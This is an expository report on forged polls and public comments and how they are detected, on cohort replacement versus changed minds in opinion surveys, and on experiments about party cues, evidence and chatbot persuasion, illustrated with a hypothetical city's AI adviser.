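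The polls fooled a campaign and at least one newspaper, but the main polling databases excluded them. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that The New York Times and FiftyPlusOne, which both compile polls, left the polls out because they lacked basic details, such as who ran the firm, Median Strategies. Both organizations wrote to the firm and got no reply. Mary Radcliffe, who heads research at FiftyPlusOne, said the polls might have been included if the firm had given plausible answers to her questions. A language model could write such answers in seconds, along with a convincing statement of methods.

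Comparing the fake Wisconsin poll with other polls would not have exposed it. It showed Francesca Hong leading David Crowley by 23 points in the Democratic primary, and The Daily Wire notes that several genuine polls, including one by Marquette University Law School, also put her more than 20 points ahead. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* reports that Crowley won by half a point. The fake was about as accurate as the real polls because anyone can copy the consensus. An invented poll that agrees with the others also does harm by making a mistaken consensus look better supported.

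Some forgers may have money at stake. Within fifteen minutes after the Los Angeles poll appeared, the price of a bet on Bass at Kalshi, a prediction market, rose from about 63 to 65 cents. Median Strategies said nobody involved had placed such bets.

An adviser can guard against forged polls by refusing to use one until it has confirmed that the polling firm exists and has seen the individual responses. A forger could fabricate the responses too, so the adviser should also check with the company said to have carried out the interviews that they took place, using contact details it found independently.

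### Campaigns that real people join

A public comment is forged if the person named on it did not agree to it, regardless of who or what wrote the text. Charities, unions and companies have long given supporters letters to sign, and if a thousand people each choose to send the same letter, every copy is a genuine expression of its sender's view. A comment is also genuine if a resident uses a chatbot to phrase her own objection. A clerk who writes an original letter and signs a neighbour's name without permission has committed forgery, even though no AI was involved.

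California's SB 1159, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026, forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a person has submitted information to a government agency. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) lets people use AI for their own comments as long as the volume is reasonably consistent with ordinary participation. The ban covers only forgery that involves AI, so if Clevinger is right that CiviClick used no AI, the law would not apply to a repeat of the 2025 campaign, even if some of the emails were forged.

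The law also lets agencies check for AI with tools that meet the standards of an earlier act. According to the analysis in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), that act requires tools for audio, images and video, which can't check the text of an email. Even a perfect detector of AI text would be of limited use, because it could not distinguish a resident who used a chatbot to write a comment from a forger who did the same.

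Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill. Oakland Privacy argued that officials cannot accurately separate genuine bulk comments from fraudulent ones without intruding on the people who sent them, and noted that Californians may comment at local meetings under an alias. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could declare someone to be an AI and leave their comment off the record. The legislature addressed part of this concern by adding the protection for people who use AI themselves. The rest of the concern applies especially to an automated adviser, because it could repeat the same mistaken rejection thousands of times before anyone noticed.

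Someone can also consent to a comment while hardly expressing a view, for example by ticking a box to enter a prize draw without noticing that it authorises a letter to the FCC. A genuine comment may rest on a false belief. Takemura reports that the Southern California Gas Company and its allies spread misleading information about the air rules. Some people at the board meeting called the rules a mandate, although residents could still have bought gas appliances. Their comments were their own, so it would have been wrong to discard them as forgeries.

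### Methods of detection

Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that some American agencies are considering systems to screen out AI-generated comments. Investigators have several older methods for detecting forged comments, and AI-written text weakens some of them much more than others.

The most direct way to detect forged comments is to contact a random sample of the listed senders. If 60 of them all reply and all confirm, the forged share is probably below 5%, because a higher share would almost certainly have produced at least one denial. Even a few contacts can establish that some forgery took place. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named as senders had not written them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people told the San Francisco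 Chronicle that they had never sent the comments on air rules that carried their names. The method works equally well on AI-written comments because it doesn't depend on the wording. However, if the forger controls the email address on a comment, an AI agent could answer the verification email. Investigators can prevent that by writing to the person's home or using contact details from an official register.

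Checking comments for similar text is an easier test. Software breaks each comment into overlapping runs of, say, three words, and divides the number of runs that two comments share by the number of different runs in both. "Please reject the charge because it hurts small shops" and "please reject the charge because it hurts working families" share five runs out of nine, a similarity of 56%. Someone can defeat this test by having a language model reword the same message thousands of times. For example, "Local traders can't afford this new fee" shares no runs with either sentence. Newer software compares meanings instead of words and would group all three, but it would also group residents who had independently thought of the same objection. Similarity can show that comments have a common source, but not whether the people named on them agreed to them. An adviser that discarded comments for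 being alike would remove a template that a thousand real people signed, which scores 100%, and keep a batch of well-varied forgeries, which scores close to zero.

Timing is similarly weak evidence of forgery. Thousands of comments in one hour, or one every four seconds through the night, suggest that a machine is submitting them. But a charity's newsletter to its members can also produce a burst, and a platform that collects signatures may submit them all in one batch. A forger can use a simple timer to spread comments over plausible hours. With AI, the forger can also make each comment respond to that day's news, so that the flow looks like a public debate.

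Coordinated accounts are harder to disguise. Investigators look for comments under different names that share an email address, network address or device, or that come from accounts created on the same day. AI agents can give each account its own history and style, but the forger still has to obtain thousands of separate addresses and connections. A shared address can also be innocent. CiviClick's use of a single address for several senders is consistent with forgery, but also with a platform sending emails on behalf of people who signed up. Coordinated accounts can also distort social media polls. *Social media polls deliberately skew political realities* (Grabowicz et al., 2024) found that questionable votes had significantly skewed election polls on Twitter in 2016 and 2020, and that many of these votes may have come from troll farms.

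Agencies can also ask for more proof when people submit a comment. The Southern California district is considering a secure portal and human verification. Kelly Hickler, a planning consultant, suggests light checks such as asking for a postcode, since people who fear a data leak may not comment at all. Asking for a postcode would not have stopped the lead generators of 2017, who had full addresses. Stronger checks stop more forgers but also deter more residents, and the residents who give up may differ from those who persist.

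Comparing comments with an independent probability survey, which picks people at random from the whole population, avoids much of this difficulty. Suppose 90% of Eastmere's comments favour the charge but only 49% of surveyed residents do. The gap doesn't prove forgery, because people who write to a council usually feel more strongly than those who don't. A sudden change in the gap is more suspicious. If supportive comments triple in a month while the survey stays flat, someone has either organised supporters or invented them, and contacting a sample of senders can help show which.

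AI that writes convincing comments still cannot alter the answers people give in person to an interviewer who visits randomly chosen addresses. A survey can itself be fabricated, which is a reason for Eastmere's council to commission its own. That survey would also give the adviser an estimate of what residents say they want that doesn't depend on whether the comments are forged. The adviser can then read the comments for their arguments, since a sound argument about delivery vans is worth the council's attention even if the name under it is false.

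## Repeated surveys and panels: separating new people from changed minds

Once Eastmere's adviser has survey results it trusts, it can ask whether residents changed their minds or whether the city now has different residents. Surveys nearly always record each respondent's age, which helps answer this. If support for the charge has risen over the past ten years among residents born in the 1960s, the arrival of a younger generation cannot explain that rise.

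### Firebaugh's decomposition

Firebaugh turned this comparison into a calculation that works on any repeated cross-section. It begins with a regression, which finds the equation that best predicts people's answers from the year of the survey and the year they were born:

support = a + b × survey year + c × birth year + error

Support is 100 for a respondent who favours the charge and 0 for anyone else, so the results are in percentage points. The year coefficient, b, is the average difference in support between people of the same birth year who took the survey a year apart, and the birth-year coefficient, c, is the average difference between people in the same survey who were born a year apart. The error is the difference between a person's actual support and the support the equation predicts for them.

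Now average the equation over everyone in the first survey, do the same for the last survey, and subtract one from the other. The constant a drops out:

change in support = b × years elapsed + c × change in mean birth year + change in average error

The term with b is intracohort change, the term with c is cohort replacement, and the change in average error is the residual.

Suppose Eastmere has asked about the charge every five years for 20 years, and support has risen from 40% to 52%. Its generations differ by less than the 45 points assumed earlier. The regression gives a year coefficient of 0.4 and a birth-year coefficient of 0.35, and the average respondent in the last survey was born 12 years later than the average respondent in the first. Intracohort change is 0.4 × 20, or 8 points. Replacement is 0.35 × 12, or 4.2 points. About two thirds of the rise came from change within cohorts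 and one third from turnover.

The mean birth year rose by only 12 years over the 20 years because the city aged, and the average adult is now eight years older. If the age structure had stayed the same, the mean birth year would have risen by 20 years, and replacement would have added 7 points.

The two parts add up to 12.2 points, which leaves a residual of −0.2. Residuals arise because the equation fits straight lines to changes that may not have been steady. If support had jumped after a fatal crash and then slipped back, a straight line fitted to all five surveys would miss some of them, perhaps including the first or the last. Sampling error in those two surveys adds to the mismatch. A residual of 0.2 points is harmless, but one of 5 points would mean that the equation describes the period badly and that the adviser should split it into shorter ones. With only two surveys, the residual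 is always zero because a straight line can pass through any two points, so a zero residual in that case doesn't show that the equation is accurate.

The labels can also mislead when people move into and out of a city. If a university opens and thousands of 20-year-olds arrive, the mean birth year rises and the newcomers count as cohort replacement, even without any deaths. The formula also yields intracohort change when cyclists in their forties move in and drivers in their forties leave, even though nobody has changed their mind.

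### Same-sex relationships

American attitudes to same-sex relationships are a good test of the method because they changed so much. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) used answers from 39,772 people in the General Social Survey (GSS) to a question about sexual relations between two adults of the same sex. Between 1973 and 2018, the share answering "not wrong at all" rose by 47 points, to 58%. The figures below are in percentage points, and the residual is the total minus the two components.

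| Period | Total change | Intracohort change | Cohort replacement | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–2018 | 47.0 | 27.2 | 17.4 | 2.4 |
| 1973–1991 | 3.5 | −4.6 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| 1991–2002 | 16.9 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 2002–2018 | 26.6 | 21.0 | 8.2 | −2.6 |

Over the whole period, changes within cohorts contributed more than turnover did, but the balance varied greatly over time. Up to 1991, a nearly flat total hid two opposing changes, as more accepting cohorts replaced less accepting ones while the members of each cohort became less accepting. The residual for those years is almost as large as the total change, so the directions of the two changes are more reliable than their exact sizes.

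Cohort replacement added about 0.3 points a year before 1991 and about 0.5 a year after 2002. Between the same periods, change within cohorts went from −0.3 points a year to +1.3. Firebaugh found the same pattern in views on gender roles, where turnover was steady and changes of mind were erratic.

Kranjac and Wagmiller then adjusted for changes in the population's race, family structure, region, education, political views and religious attendance. Change within cohorts over the whole period barely differed after the adjustment, but the contribution of cohort replacement fell by 46%. Nearly half of that contribution may therefore reflect later cohorts' differences in characteristics such as education and religious attendance. It is hard to say more, because a person's political views may come from the same upbringing that made them accept same-sex relationships.

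### Age, period and cohort

Firebaugh's method separates change within cohorts from turnover between them. Researchers often also want to separate three influences on opinion. An age effect is a change that comes with growing older, such as finding it harder to cycle. A period effect comes from events that affect people of every age at once. A cohort effect is the lasting influence of the conditions in which people grew up.

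No survey can separate the three without help, because a person's age equals the survey year minus their birth year. Suppose each year of age changes support by A points, each calendar year by P points, and each later year of birth by C points:

support = constant + A × age + P × survey year + C × birth year

Replacing age with survey year minus birth year gives

support = constant + (A + P) × survey year + (C − A) × birth year

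This is Firebaugh's regression again, and it shows what his coefficients contain. The year coefficient mixes age and period effects, and the birth-year coefficient mixes cohort and age effects. In Eastmere, A + P is 0.4 and C − A is 0.35. Two equations cannot fix three unknowns, so infinitely many combinations fit, including these:

| Explanation | One year older (A) | One calendar year later (P) | Born one year later (C) |
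|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing makes no difference | 0 | +0.40 | +0.35 |
| Generations do not differ | −0.35 | +0.75 | 0 |
| Events make no difference | +0.40 | 0 | +0.75 |

All three explanations predict the same answer from every respondent, so interviewing more people would not help to choose between them. The split into 8 points and 4.2 points holds under all three, because younger residents did support the charge more than the people they replaced.

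The forecasts differ, though. Suppose the calendar-year effect stopped, perhaps because a long campaign for cleaner air ended, while the mean birth year kept rising by 0.6 years annually. If ageing makes no difference, turnover will keep raising support by 0.21 points a year, but if generations do not differ, today's young supporters will become less supportive as they age, and support will fall by 0.14 points a year. An adviser that told the council to expect growing support because young people are more supportive would be assuming that they will remain so as they age.

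In *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis*, Fosse and Winship (2023) recommend starting with a description that needs no such assumption. They build on the work of the demographer Norman Ryder, who considered the separate contributions of age, period and cohort "a question without an answer". Their method reports two trends. The trend within cohorts follows each cohort through time and equals A + P, or 0.4 points a year in Eastmere. The trend between cohorts compares people of the same age in different years, such as 30-year-olds in 2006 and 30-year-olds in 2026, and equals C + P, or 0.75 points a year. The trend between cohorts differs from Firebaugh's birth-year coefficient, which compares people of different ages within one survey.

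Fosse and Winship tried the method on how strongly Americans identify with a political party, using GSS answers from 63,128 people. A plain graph of the cohorts was too jagged to read. The model showed that members of a cohort became more partisan over time, but that each cohort was less partisan than earlier ones had been at the same age. These two strong trends partly cancelled out, so the average alone would understate both.

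Estimating the three effects separately requires an assumption from outside the survey. In their earlier *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects* (2019), Fosse and Winship point out that bends and jumps in the effects can be identified without one, and only the slopes cannot. A sudden rise among all age groups in a single year, for example, would show up as a period effect. They propose putting bounds on the slopes, which replaces one strong assumption with weaker ones about the direction or size of an effect.

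Eastmere's adviser might assume that ageing never makes people keener on the charge and that being born later never makes them less keen. Then A lies between −0.35 and 0, C lies between 0 and 0.35, and P lies between 0.40 and 0.75. These ranges are wide, but P is positive throughout, so if both assumptions hold, something raised support across all ages. If residents tend to give up driving in old age, though, ageing might well make them keener, and P could then be below 0.40.

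### Which opinions change by replacement

More than a third of American adults favoured a law against interracial marriage in 1972. Thirty years later, so few did that the General Social Survey (GSS) dropped the question. Vaisey (2023) estimates in the talk *Cohorts and Cultural Change* that about 85% of the change in attitudes to interracial marriage came from cohort replacement.

A 2011 report by the polling firm Gallup suggests that many people did change their minds. Over the previous 20 years, approval of marriage between black and white Americans had risen by 30 points or more within every cohort, which turnover cannot explain. Some of the disagreement may come from the questions, since a person could oppose a ban on such marriages and still disapprove of them. The model in Vaisey's talk assumes that opinion follows a simple curve over the life course, then compares how much periods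 and cohorts vary around it. When opinion moves steadily in one direction for decades, the split between period and cohort depends heavily on that kind of assumption. The 85% figure is best read as one model's estimate, and does not show that hardly anyone changed their mind about interracial marriage.

Opinion on abortion has followed a different pattern. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* (2026) finds very small differences between American generations and larger ones between survey years. Views became more conservative in the 1980s, more liberal in the 1990s and sharply more conservative around the turn of the century, and have since drifted in a liberal direction. Generational turnover is too slow and steady to cause a reversal every ten years. Using a demographic model, Morgan similarly finds that turnover cannot account for much of the change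 in American racial attitudes since 2012.

In *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (2024), Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey looked for a general rule about which opinions shift through new people and which through changed minds. They analysed 56 questions that the World Values Survey asked in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. They also asked 802 people, about 100 in each country, how hard most of their compatriots would find it to discuss each question. Suicide, abortion and euthanasia ranked among the hardest to discuss in most countries.

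For each question they fitted two models. The simpler one predicts a person's answer from their birth cohort alone, as if nobody changed their mind in adulthood. The fuller one also lets each cohort's average answer change over time. Their measure, τ (tau), is the variation that the simpler model explains divided by the variation that the fuller one explains. In simulated data, τ was 0.98 when cohorts never changed and 0.07 when all cohorts started out alike and changed together.

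Most opinions had changed little in four decades. Opinions on topics that are hard to discuss had changed about as much as others, but they tended to have a higher τ, meaning that cohort differences explained more of the variation. A rise of one standard deviation in difficulty was associated with a rise in τ of about 0.15 in both Mexico and Sweden, which Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey do not consider a large effect. Change within cohorts was more common for confidence in institutions, such as trust in Argentina's courts around the time of the trials of its military rulers.

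The study suggests two explanations. People may treat their views on such topics as central to who they are, or they may discuss these topics so rarely that they never learn what others think. A third possibility is preference falsification, in which people who have privately changed their minds keep giving the answer they consider safe. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Its figures also aren't directly comparable to those from Firebaugh's method. For American views on homosexuality, τ is about 0.67, while Kranjac and Wagmiller attribute only 37% of the rise in acceptance to replacement. The two studies use different surveys and measure different things. The 37% is a share of the change over time, while the 0.67 is a share of the explained differences between people, including differences between old and young that existed before the first survey. An AI that averaged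 "percentage due to replacement" across several studies would produce a meaningless number.

### Whether changed answers last

With a panel survey, an adviser can largely rule out turnover as the cause of a shift over a few years. But a resident who opposed the charge in the first interview and supports it in the second may change back, and Zaller and Feldman's work implies that a good deal of switching is temporary. It takes a third interview to show whether a change lasted.

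Kiley and Vaisey used the third interview to compare two accounts of how adults form opinions. Under active updating, a person starts from their last answer and adjusts it in light of whatever has happened since:

answer now = previous answer + new influences

Each adjustment carries over into later answers. Under settled dispositions, a person has a fixed baseline, and events move them away from it only for a time:

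answer now = personal baseline + temporary influences

Imagine a resident who was against the charge in the first interview and for it in the second. If she updates actively, her second answer is the best guide to her third. If she has a settled disposition, one of the two answers was a departure from her baseline, and nobody can say which, so both are equally good guides. Kiley and Vaisey put the two possibilities into one equation:

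predicted third answer = constant + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

The number φ (phi) is the weight on the more recent answer. It should be 0.5 if dispositions are settled and approach 1 if people update. The number β (beta) measures how predictable the third answer is, and is close to zero when people answer at random.

Kiley and Vaisey applied the equation to 183 questions from three GSS panels between 2006 and 2014, each of which interviewed people three times, about two years apart. One question was whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes were temporary, about half of those people, or 129, should have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. They take the excess of 18 people as the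 evidence of lasting change. If we assume instead that everyone who had really changed kept the new answer and half of the rest repeated it by chance, the count is 37. Either way, fewer than 2% of the sample had changed for good. φ was 0.62 for this question, higher than for three quarters of the others.

They found no sign of active updating on 75 of the 183 questions, about 40%, and it was weak on most of the rest. They estimate that fewer than 1% of people made a lasting change on the typical question, and no more than 5% on any question.

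The exceptions included all six questions about gay rights, which showed updating during years when leading Democrats and some Republicans came out in favour of same-sex marriage. Support for legalising marijuana also rose a good deal in this period, and the two trends would look alike on a graph of national totals. But the panels showed only weak updating on marijuana, so Kiley and Vaisey attribute that change mainly to cohort replacement.

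Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ of all. It was 0.95 in the panel that ran from 2008 to 2012 and 0.57 in the one that ran from 2010 to 2014. The president changed between the first two interviews of the earlier panel, so people were answering the same question about a different administration. The same could happen in Eastmere if the council doubled the proposed price between two interviews. Residents who turned against "the charge" would be judging a new policy, and their view of the old one might not have changed.

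All signs of updating disappeared after age 30 on whether most people can be trusted and on whether a person is liberal or conservative. However, only 22 questions showed consistent differences by age, and on eight of them older people updated more.

Kiley and Vaisey's test does not detect a shift in opinion that is the same for everyone. If a report on air quality raised every resident's support by the same amount on a ten-point scale, the constant in the equation would absorb the whole change, and φ would be no higher than before. A finding of "no active updating" is therefore compatible with the entire public having learned something, so the adviser has to look at the average as well as at φ. Careless answers and misread questions also look like temporary changes, and they pull φ towards 0.5.

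### A second test of the same panels

Vaisey and Kiley (2021) returned to the same data in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*. The earlier test measured only how well the first two answers predicted the third, while the new one uses the whole pattern of answers. If each answer builds on the last, answers four years apart should be less alike than answers two years apart. For example, a correlation of 0.6 over two years would shrink to about 0.36 over four (0.6 × 0.6). If people keep returning to a baseline, the correlation should be 0.6 over either interval.

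They estimated six versions of the two accounts, four with updating and two without, for each question in each panel, or 536 sets of answers in all. A version without updating fitted best in 71% of the sets and a version with updating in 16%. In the other 13%, neither kind fitted clearly better. The results favoured settled dispositions in all three panels for 69 questions, and updating in all three for only three questions: whether people read a newspaper, go to bars, and have a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method, because a gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it.

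A resident with no real view of the charge, who answers almost at random each time, also counts as having a settled opinion in this sense, because none of her changes last. The finding is that people who change their answer to a survey question are more likely to return to their earlier answer than to keep the new one. An adviser that sees residents switch after a week of headlines should wait for another round of interviews before it treats the new figure as the city's view.

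The panels found that few adults change their minds for good, while Kranjac and Wagmiller attribute 27 points of a 47-point rise to change within cohorts. These findings are compatible, partly because gay rights was the main exception in the panels too, and partly because each panel lasted only about four years. In Eastmere, intracohort change of 0.4 points a year would add up to 1.6 points over four years, or 20 people in a panel of 1,250. Neither test would reliably detect those 20 people among hundreds of temporary switches. Over 20 years, the same slow movement produced 8 points. The panels are therefore good evidence against sudden mass conversions on most subjects, but poor evidence against gradual change.

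### Changed answers within two weeks

Noise is easier to study when the interviews are days apart, since people's values have less time to change. Keswani and colleagues asked participants to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, with 60 such choices in each of up to five sessions. The descriptions covered eight traits, such as how many children depended on the patient, how many years of life the patient stood to gain and how much the patient drank. The same six cases came up twice in every session.

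Keswani and colleagues measured two kinds of stability: how often a participant gave the same answer to the same case, and whether the participant's way of deciding stayed the same. To estimate the second, they fitted a small model to each person's choices in each session. The model showed how much weight the person seemed to put on each trait, and the researchers checked whether the models from different sessions were similar. A participant could change their answer to a close case while weighing the traits much as before.

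Dividing the participants at the midpoint of each measure produced four groups, which seemed to change their answers for different reasons:

- 147 people had stable answers and stable models. Over the sessions they relied more and more on the trait that mattered most to them. Another 49 people, with stable answers but less stable models, simplified in a similar way.
- 55 people had unstable answers but stable models. They took many traits into account in every session, and their weights changed little, yet they often reversed themselves on the same case.
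- 153 people were unstable on both measures. The weights they put on the traits moved a great deal from one session to the next, and they answered faster than the group of 55.

The evidence does not establish that the 153 were careless or that the 147 were thoughtful. Participants who simplified may have worked out what they really cared about, or they may have grown tired and stopped reading the rest of the description. The 153 may have been reconsidering their values, but their shifting weights could also be a by-product of the method. A model has to estimate eight weights from 60 choices, so a person who makes some of those choices at random will appear to change their weights even if their values stay the same.

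The differences matter for an AI that learns from such answers. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's choices and tested it on choices held out from training. One type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 stable people. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since no model can predict an answer that the person would reverse the next day. But for the unstable group, the models also tended to get worse as more choices separated training from testing. A single language model trained on everyone's choices narrowed the gap to 5 points by doing worse for every group.

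A developer who asks each question only once cannot tell a considered judgment from a tired one, and will train the AI on both. Repeating questions helps. Few people revise their values within half an hour, so if someone gives two different answers to the same case in one session, the difference is mostly noise. If answers from different weeks disagree much more often than answers from the same session, the excess is a rough measure of real change.

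The remedy depends on why people's answers changed. Giving recent answers more weight works for people whose views have developed, but for people who answer erratically it makes the AI follow their latest whim. Training methods that tolerate noise work for erratic answers, but would treat a real change of mind as noise. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers cannot tell from choices alone which case applies, and should also ask people for their reasons.

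Dropping the unstable participants would bias an AI trained on the rest towards people who weigh only one or two considerations, because the people with the most stable answers and models also used the simplest rules. Fatigue can also distort the total for a whole population. Random reversals would largely cancel out, but if tired residents all judge the plan only by the price of the charge, their answers move in the same direction, and a long questionnaire could produce a shift by itself.

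### Why the cause stays hidden

Decompositions and panels show who changed and whether the change lasted, but not why. Acceptance of same-sex relationships grew fastest within cohorts after 2002. During that period, Massachusetts became the first American state to allow same-sex marriage, more gay people came out to their families and colleagues, television showed more gay characters, and campaigners began to speak of equal rights. Kranjac and Wagmiller say their results fit theories about campaign arguments and personal contact, but do not claim that either caused the change. Kiley and Vaisey connect the updating in their panels with the change among party leaders, which would make it a response to an elite cue. A parent who changed her mind because her son came out had learned something new, but she would have given the same three answers in the panel as someone who followed party leaders.

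A panel gives better evidence of why people changed their minds when its interviews happen to fall before and after a sudden event, such as a party reversing its position. The GSS panels had no such timing on most subjects, and many things could have changed people's minds in the two years between interviews.

Cohort replacement has hidden causes too. If views on many subjects settle before 30, and often before the age at which the GSS starts interviewing people, then the cues, events and falsehoods people encounter in their youth will show up decades later as differences between cohorts. Suppose Eastmere's camera firm had once paid for road-safety lessons in the city's schools and used them to teach its invented figures about child deaths. Twenty years later, Firebaugh's method would show that replacement was contributing steadily to the shift, and the panels would show that the former pupils'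 views were settled. Both results would be correct, but the adviser would still be passing on the effects of the firm's deception.

It might be able to find the trace if the lessons began suddenly. Support should then jump between the last birth year that missed them and the first that received them, and Fosse and Winship's analysis can identify such a jump. If the firm had instead expanded the lessons gradually from school to school, support would change gradually across birth years, much as it would with rising education or better cycle paths.

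## Randomised experiments on facts, party cues and AI persuasion

Panels seldom show what changed a person's mind, but a randomised experiment can, because it assigns what each person sees at random. If 1,000 randomly chosen Eastmere residents read the city's air-quality measurements and another 1,000 read nothing, the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance. Any gap in support too large to be explained by chance must come from reading the measurements.

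### Separating a cue from an argument

Politicians who take a position usually give reasons for it, so voters tend to meet the cue and the argument together. A factorial design separates them by assigning each one at random, independently of the other. With one cue and one argument, this makes four groups. Suppose everyone in an Eastmere experiment votes for a party whose leader opposes the charge, and the evidence is the air-quality report, which favours it. Support might come out like this:

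| | No evidence | Read the air-quality report |
|---|---|---|
| Not told the leader's position | 40% | 46% |
| Told that the leader opposes the charge | 32% | 38% |

The report raises support by 6 points in both rows, and the leader's position lowers it by 8 points in both columns. The two influences simply add up. If the bottom right figure were 33%, the report would be worth only 1 point to people who knew their leader's view, and it would look as though the cue had made them discount the evidence. Statisticians call this difference the interaction:

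interaction = (both − cue only) − (evidence only − neither)

The interaction is zero in the table and would be −5 with the lower figure. It is hard to measure precisely because chance affects all four groups. With 500 people in each group, its margin of error is about 8.5 points, so a researcher could not tell −5 from zero. Getting the margin below 5 points takes nearly 1,500 people in each group.

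A party cue can outweigh the evidence even when the interaction between them is zero. In the table, people who received both the report and their leader's opposition ended at 38%, below the 40% for people who received neither. They took the report into account, but their leader's opposition had a larger effect.

### Trump's name on liberal and conservative policies

When a conservative Republican agrees with a Republican president, she may be following her party or her principles. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, could separate the two because Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions, so they could accurately attribute either kind to him. If Republicans follow their principles, learning that Trump supports a policy should move them only when the policy is conservative.

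Some people accepted Trump's position whether it was liberal or conservative. Those most likely to do so were strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics, and self-described conservatives. The conservatives are the most surprising group, since they were willing to support liberal policies when Trump's name was on them. Barber and Pope conclude that group loyalty motivates opinion more strongly than ideological principle does.

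But *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, the follow-up study, found that people resist a party cue that points the "wrong" way on an issue they care about. And an experiment on whether voters follow a leader doesn't show how they respond to a good argument against the leader's position. Testing that requires the four groups of the factorial design.

### When the leader and the evidence disagree

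Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand ran such an experiment in September 2021 with more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Trump or Joe Biden in 2020. Tappin and Rand describe it in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?* Each person gave an opinion on 5 of 24 policy issues, for about 25,000 answers in total. One question was whether the military should be allowed to use techniques such as waterboarding on suspected terrorists. Some Trump voters were told that Trump approved. Others read a paragraph citing a 2014 Senate report's finding that such techniques rarely produced reliable intelligence. The rest saw both or neither.

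Hearing the leader's position moved people towards it, as earlier experiments had found. The paragraph also moved people, by a similar amount whether or not they knew that their leader disagreed with it. The pattern was similar across issues, demographic groups and types of cue. Brailey and Kelly independently repeated the analysis in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and found that the results held under several further checks.

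The design favoured evidence over party cues more than real politics does. *Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023), a press release from MIT, acknowledges that the leaders' positions came without the justifications and talking points that partisan media usually supply. When a party reverses its position in real life, its supporters hear such justifications for months. Different messages might also have produced different results.

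The experiment doesn't establish the press release's further claim that cues work because they contain useful information, rather than through blind loyalty. A voter could, out of pure loyalty, add a fixed amount of support to anything her leader endorses and still weigh every argument fairly. Her answers would show the same additive pattern as those of someone who treated the leader as a well-informed adviser. The experiment does count against the idea that a cue stops people from taking in opposing evidence, so Eastmere's adviser has no reason to assume that voters who followed the mayor will ignore the air-quality report.

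### What people read into a cue

A party cue can also change what people think they are judging. In *What's in a Cue?*, Slothuus, Skytte and Bisgaard ran four experiments on different policy areas with different parties as sponsors. People "saw" substantially different policies depending on the sponsoring party's reputation.

Suppose two groups of Eastmere residents are told only that a particular party has proposed a charge for driving into the centre. One group hears that it was the business party and assumes that delivery vans will be exempt. The other hears that it was the green party and assumes that the money will pay for buses. If support differs between the groups, a researcher could report the difference as a party cue effect, even though each resident may have judged the policy they imagined entirely on its merits. In that case, the cue worked as information about the policy, so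 "elite cue" and "new information" are not competing explanations of the shift.

This may also resolve an apparent conflict between two findings. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which policy information weakened the influence of party cues, while effortful thinking on its own did not. But in the 2021 experiment a leader's cue left the effect of evidence unchanged, and because interactions are symmetric, the evidence must also have left the effect of the cue unchanged. Perhaps the results differ because a description of a policy removes the need to guess its content from the sponsor's name, whereas readers of an argument against waterboarding already know what the policy is and only have to decide whether it is right.

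Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* found further evidence that people treat cues partly as information. In three survey experiments, people followed their party much less when they learned that lobbying by interest groups and campaign donors had led it to adopt its position. The party and its position were the same, but the endorsement had become a poorer guide to whether the policy was good. The news might also have made people angry with the party and therefore less loyal to it.

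Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023) used a different method to separate the effect of the messenger from that of the message. Participants heard Barack Obama or Trump give speeches for and against immigrants, or heard an actor read the same words. When a leader's message was unexpected, it swayed members of his own party more than the words alone did. This is consistent with listeners drawing conclusions from cues, since they learn little from a predictable endorsement.

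Some of these conclusions will be false. Suppose the mayor's voters back the charge because they assume she would exempt residents, but the plan exempts nobody. They support a policy that is not on offer, though she has not deceived them. The adviser can detect this by asking people what they think the charge would cost and who would pay it. It could then give a random half of them the real terms. If the mayor's influence disappears in that half, people were using her name to guess the terms. If it remains, they are either loyal to her or trust her judgment on matters the terms don't settle.

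### How much a chatbot can move opinion

Unlike a political advertisement, a chatbot can answer someone's objections for as long as they keep typing. Two large studies published in December 2025 measured how much difference this makes.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. In each conversation, a model tried to persuade a participant of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. The average effect was 9.4 points. OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points with a single 200-word message and by almost 3 points more when it could talk with them.

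Tailoring messages to each person, the source of much of the worry about AI persuasion, added less than half a point. The training a model receives after its initial training mattered more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. The instruction given to the model also mattered more than tailoring. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight instructions, including to tell stories and to appeal to the listener's own moral values. The most effective was to provide facts and evidence, which had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive.

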